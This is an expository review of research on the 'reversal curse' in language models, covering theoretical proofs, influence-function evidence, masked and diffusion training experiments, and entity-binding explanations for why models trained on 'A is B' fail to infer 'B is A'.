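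*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts with about the simplest model that shares weights, which has fixed random embeddings and one trainable matrix Θ. If n is the vector for a name and d the vector for a description, the forward score is nᵀΘd and the reverse score is dᵀΘn. The two can differ because Θ need not be symmetric.

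A short calculation shows how much one forward step helps in reverse. The step adds η n(d − d̄)ᵀ to Θ, where d̄ is the average of all output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. The reverse score of the right name, minus that of a wrong name n′, changes by

η × (d · n) × [ (d − d̄) · (n − n′) ]

With one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, d · n is zero and the model reduces to the toy table. Random vectors of length 1 overlap slightly. In 1,000 dimensions, the expected reverse gain is about a thousandth of the forward gain, so raising the description's log-probability by 10 would raise the name's by about 0.01, too little for a test on thirty facts to detect. The reverse gain becomes substantial only if the name's vector already resembles its description's vector more than other names' vectors do, and there is little reason to expect that for an invented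 person.

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this model under more demanding conditions. Every pair except one appears in training in both orders, so the model has plenty of evidence that the relation is reversible. If L is the training loss and L_rev is the loss on the one missing reversal, then with high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ [ L(t) / L(0) ]^ε

at every time t, where longer embeddings allow a smaller ε. With ε = 0.01, training could cut L to a millionth of its starting value and L_rev would still be at least 87% of where it began. This rules out recall, but it leaves some room for a weak link. In a vocabulary of 1,000 items, a fall to 87% would still let the right name's probability rise from 0.1% to about 0.24%.

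The result for a one-layer transformer is stronger. After long enough training, the forward probability approaches 1 and the reverse probability is at most 1/M, where M is the size of the vocabulary. But the assumptions reduce this transformer to the toy table. Each sentence has three tokens (entity, relation, entity), all effective weights start at zero, and there is only one earlier token to attend to. The proof tracks a matrix with one row per input entity, and the row for an entity that was never an input stays at zero.

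The researchers also trained a 24-layer model based on GPT-2, which the proofs do not cover. It saw 140 pairs in both orders and another 60 in one order only. Over ten random seeds, the probability of the right answer to the missing reversals stayed the same or fell, and was no higher than uniform guessing would give. This evidence is useful because it measures probabilities and not just generated answers, though 140 pairs are few examples for learning a general rule.

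### A margin of zero

Ma and colleagues analyze a quantity closer to the one in the likelihood test. They study a one-layer transformer that multiplies two matrices together to produce the scores, as a real transformer does. Zhu and colleagues had merged the two matrices into one. Ma and colleagues analyze how far the correct reverse answer's score exceeds the score of each other name. This margin equals the difference in log-probability, since the denominator in the probability formula cancels. The margin is exactly zero after training on forward facts alone (Theorem 3.3).

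The proof depends on a known tendency of gradient descent. When a model's weights are a product of two matrices, long training favors a solution with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the product's singular values and roughly measures how much independent structure it contains. The effect is visible with one couple. Let Alice's row hold her scores for Alice and Bob, and let Bob's row do the same. Forward training needs a score of at least 1 from Alice to Bob, and x is the untrained score from Bob to Alice:

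Alice: (0, 1); Bob: (x, 0); nuclear norm = 1 + |x|

The smallest value is at x = 0, so the model has no reason to store the reverse.

The theorem makes four strong assumptions: one-hot embeddings, fixed attention that always weights entity and relation equally, a reverse-relation vector that is the exact negative of the forward one, and a unique best solution. The assumption about the relation vectors matters least here, because in the solution the relation adds the same amount to every name's score and so cancels out of the margin. One-hot embeddings matter more, since they remove the overlap through which a forward step could affect the reverse score. The null result of the 2023 likelihood test is consistent with the theorem but too imprecise to confirm a margin of exactly zero.

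The same calculation also explains why sentences that map a name to itself, which Ma and colleagues call an identity bridge, might help. With these added, the scores from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob must be at least 1 as well:

Alice: (1, 1); Bob: (x, 1); nuclear norm = √(4 + (1 − x)²) for x ≤ 1

The norm is about 2.24 at x = 0 and falls to 2 at x = 1, so gradient descent now favors a positive score from Bob back to Alice. A second theorem proves that the margin becomes positive under the same kind of assumptions.

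For the pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, which the researchers fine-tuned on 100 randomly paired names, success depended on how these sentences were worded. With the plain version, "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversals, although the theory suggests it should. It reached the 50% success rate only with a version that repeated the forward fact six times and added two kinds of question, "The wife of Alice's husband is?" (answered with "Alice") and "The name of Bob is?" (answered with "Bob"). Since the model also learns that Alice's husband is Bob, training it on the first question is close to training it on the reverse question with Bob described instead of named.

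Success also depended heavily on name length. It was nearly 100% for one-token names, which were numbers, and about 10% for three-token names. Part of the remaining error came from a shortcut in which the model copied the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. These limits make the identity bridge better evidence that forward-only data leaves the reverse link untrained than that ordinary text would train it.

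### Evidence from pretrained models

These proofs all concern tiny models, and the experiments use small sets of artificial facts. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found a similar asymmetry in models of up to 52 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. An influence function estimates how much adding a particular text to the training data would change the probability of a particular output. It uses the model's gradients and the curvature of its loss, which avoids retraining the model for every text.

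A training text's influence fell to nearly zero when the order of its key phrases was flipped. A text with A before B could make B more probable after A, but a text with B first had almost no such effect. *The Reversal Curse* cites an example in which training texts with English before Mandarin had far more influence than those with Mandarin first. Berglund and colleagues treat this as complementary evidence. It fills a gap in their own because it doesn't rely on thirty paraphrases of an invented fact, and the measure is sensitive to small changes in probability.

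The estimates involve several approximations. Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical for a model this large, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it with a method called EK-FAC. They considered only the multilayer perceptron layers, not attention, and searched only a fraction of the training text. They also estimated the effect of a small change around the finished weights. They validated their method against another formula for such local changes, but did not establish how well that formula matches what happens in training.

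Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions perform poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behavior. These problems are a serious reason not to trust any single influence score, but they matter less when comparing two orders of the same phrases, because an error that affects both orders equally would not create a gap between them.

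The local approximation is a bigger problem for the question of meta-learning. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss nonlinear developments in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. A general ability to reverse facts, built up over millions of examples, could be such a development. Their result is therefore good evidence that one more forward text does little to improve the reverse prediction, but weaker evidence that no body of text could teach a model to reverse facts.

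### Making the name a prediction target

If models fail in reverse because they weren't trained to predict the name from the description, then adding that training should remove the failure and withholding it should bring the failure back. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested both predictions. They trained BERT-Large, which reads text in both directions, to fill in hidden tokens. They also trained Gemma-3 4B, an autoregressive model, to reproduce a complete passage after seeing a copy with some tokens hidden. To fill in a hidden name, either model has to use the description that follows it.

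On the celebrity data, BERT-Large then got 86.4% of the held-out reversals right and Gemma got 45.0%. Both scores fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name. Gemma still had to write the name when it reproduced the passage, but it could copy the name from the version just before, so it no longer practiced inferring it from the description. This is consistent with the failure of "The name of Alice is Alice", which also lets a model produce a name by copying.

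Another of their experiments tested recall without reversing the word order. They trained a masked model on sentences of the form "A, relation, B" but never hid B, so it was visible in every training example. The model then scored 0% when asked for B in the original order. A model can evidently receive an item as input many times, use it to predict others, and still be unable to produce it. This suggests that recall depends on which predictions the model was trained to make, and left-to-right training is one way of leaving some predictions out.

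*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains why training on one word order can transfer to the other in masked models. In the toy table, filling the blank in "___ is the director" trains the "director" row. If the model stores the link between "director" and the name regardless of position, it can also use it when the blank comes after "director". In experiments with single-layer models trained on only one order, a masked model answered 34% to 56% of reverse queries correctly, while an autoregressive model scored 0% in every setting.

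Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether a model that succeeds in both directions stores the fact only once. They compared its internal states just before it gave the forward and reverse answers, and found them far apart. They then trained a linear classifier on the differences between such states to see whether it could recognize the step from a fact to its reverse. In Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. In BERT, it mainly confused reversals with other facts that had the same source entity. The researchers conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries.

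This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The distances are averages over only 20 facts, and a linear classifier would miss a nonlinear rule for getting from one direction to the other. The states are also taken just before the model produces a description in one case and a name in the other, so they might differ a lot even if both drew on a single stored fact. The paper's statements also conflict on whether masked training groups facts by subject more strongly in BERT or in Gemma. The drop to 0% is much firmer evidence, and it doesn't depend on how the models store facts.

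### One entity, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that training on the missing direction works around the underlying defect, which is that a transformer fails to bind its different representations of an entity. They say it forms one representation of Barrington when it reads her name and another when it is about to write it, and what it learns about one does not carry over to the other.

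Their best evidence is that standard autoregressive transformers can learn to reverse facts when each entity has its own embedding instead of a name made of tokens. The researchers trained models on thousands of facts in both orders, then tested whether they could reverse facts about other entities that they had seen in only one order. The mean reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When they replaced the embeddings with two-token names, accuracy was 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth.

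Wang and Sun's result limits what the proofs by Zhu and colleagues can explain. The transformer Zhu and colleagues used also had one token per entity and saw other facts in both orders, yet it could not learn to reverse. Wang and Sun used far more examples, up to three million training steps, and embeddings that could change during training. At least one of these differences evidently matters, so next-word prediction by itself does not make reversal impossible.

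The researchers propose a second cause, entanglement. Two people whose names share a token activate some of the same units, so an update about one person also changes the model's representation of the other. To separate the two causes, the researchers built a model that predicts an entity's internal representation instead of its name. It learned many of the reversals, but did worse with more layers and when more entities shared each name token. Memory layers that keep the entities apart helped this model a lot but did not help a standard transformer. This supports inconsistency as the main obstacle, though the repair required knowing in advance where in the network each entity's representation would appear.

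### Word order and the meaning of a relation

A model might also fail because it hasn't learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated this possibility from word order by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. Some families appeared with both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". Others appeared with only the first sentence, and the researchers then asked the models, "Who is the son of A?" Answering "B" requires the inverse relation but keeps the trained order, with A before B.

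With suitable training, the models got more than 95% of such questions right. Accuracy was far lower, peaking at around 50%, on questions like "Who is the father of B?", which use the same relation stated in training but reverse the order. That peak is still well above the zeros on the celebrity data, perhaps because each paragraph contained several facts in shuffled order, which could put a child's name before the parent's. For people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, the gap nearly disappeared.

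*Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) had already reported a similar pattern for parents and children. Accuracy was high when the names came in the same order as in training, and the choice of relation word made almost no difference. The newer experiment is better controlled because its models could not have learned the facts from earlier training text. But it uses template sentences and mostly single training runs, and the researchers did not test the gap between the two orders in a pretrained model.

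### Where the explanations diverge

In all these accounts, learning to predict B from A does not in itself train a model to predict A from B. They differ on whether training on other facts could make up for this, as Berglund and colleagues' meta-learning argument requires. The invented families show that a model can learn an inverse relation from some people and apply it to others, as long as the order stays the same. Reversing the order is harder. Zhu and Huang's models failed even after training on other pairs, and so did Gemma with ordinary training. Wang and Sun's models succeeded only when entities had no names to spell out.

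Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Coda-Forno and colleagues believe the two directions are separate links, which would mean a model needs training on each. If Wang and Sun are right, a model with one consistent representation of Barrington could derive the second link from the first. The likelihood test could help decide between these views in a model that has seen many other facts in both orders. If the links are separate, Barrington's name would be no more probable than a wrong name after her description, but even a partly shared representation should make it more probable, though perhaps not by enough to change the model's answer.
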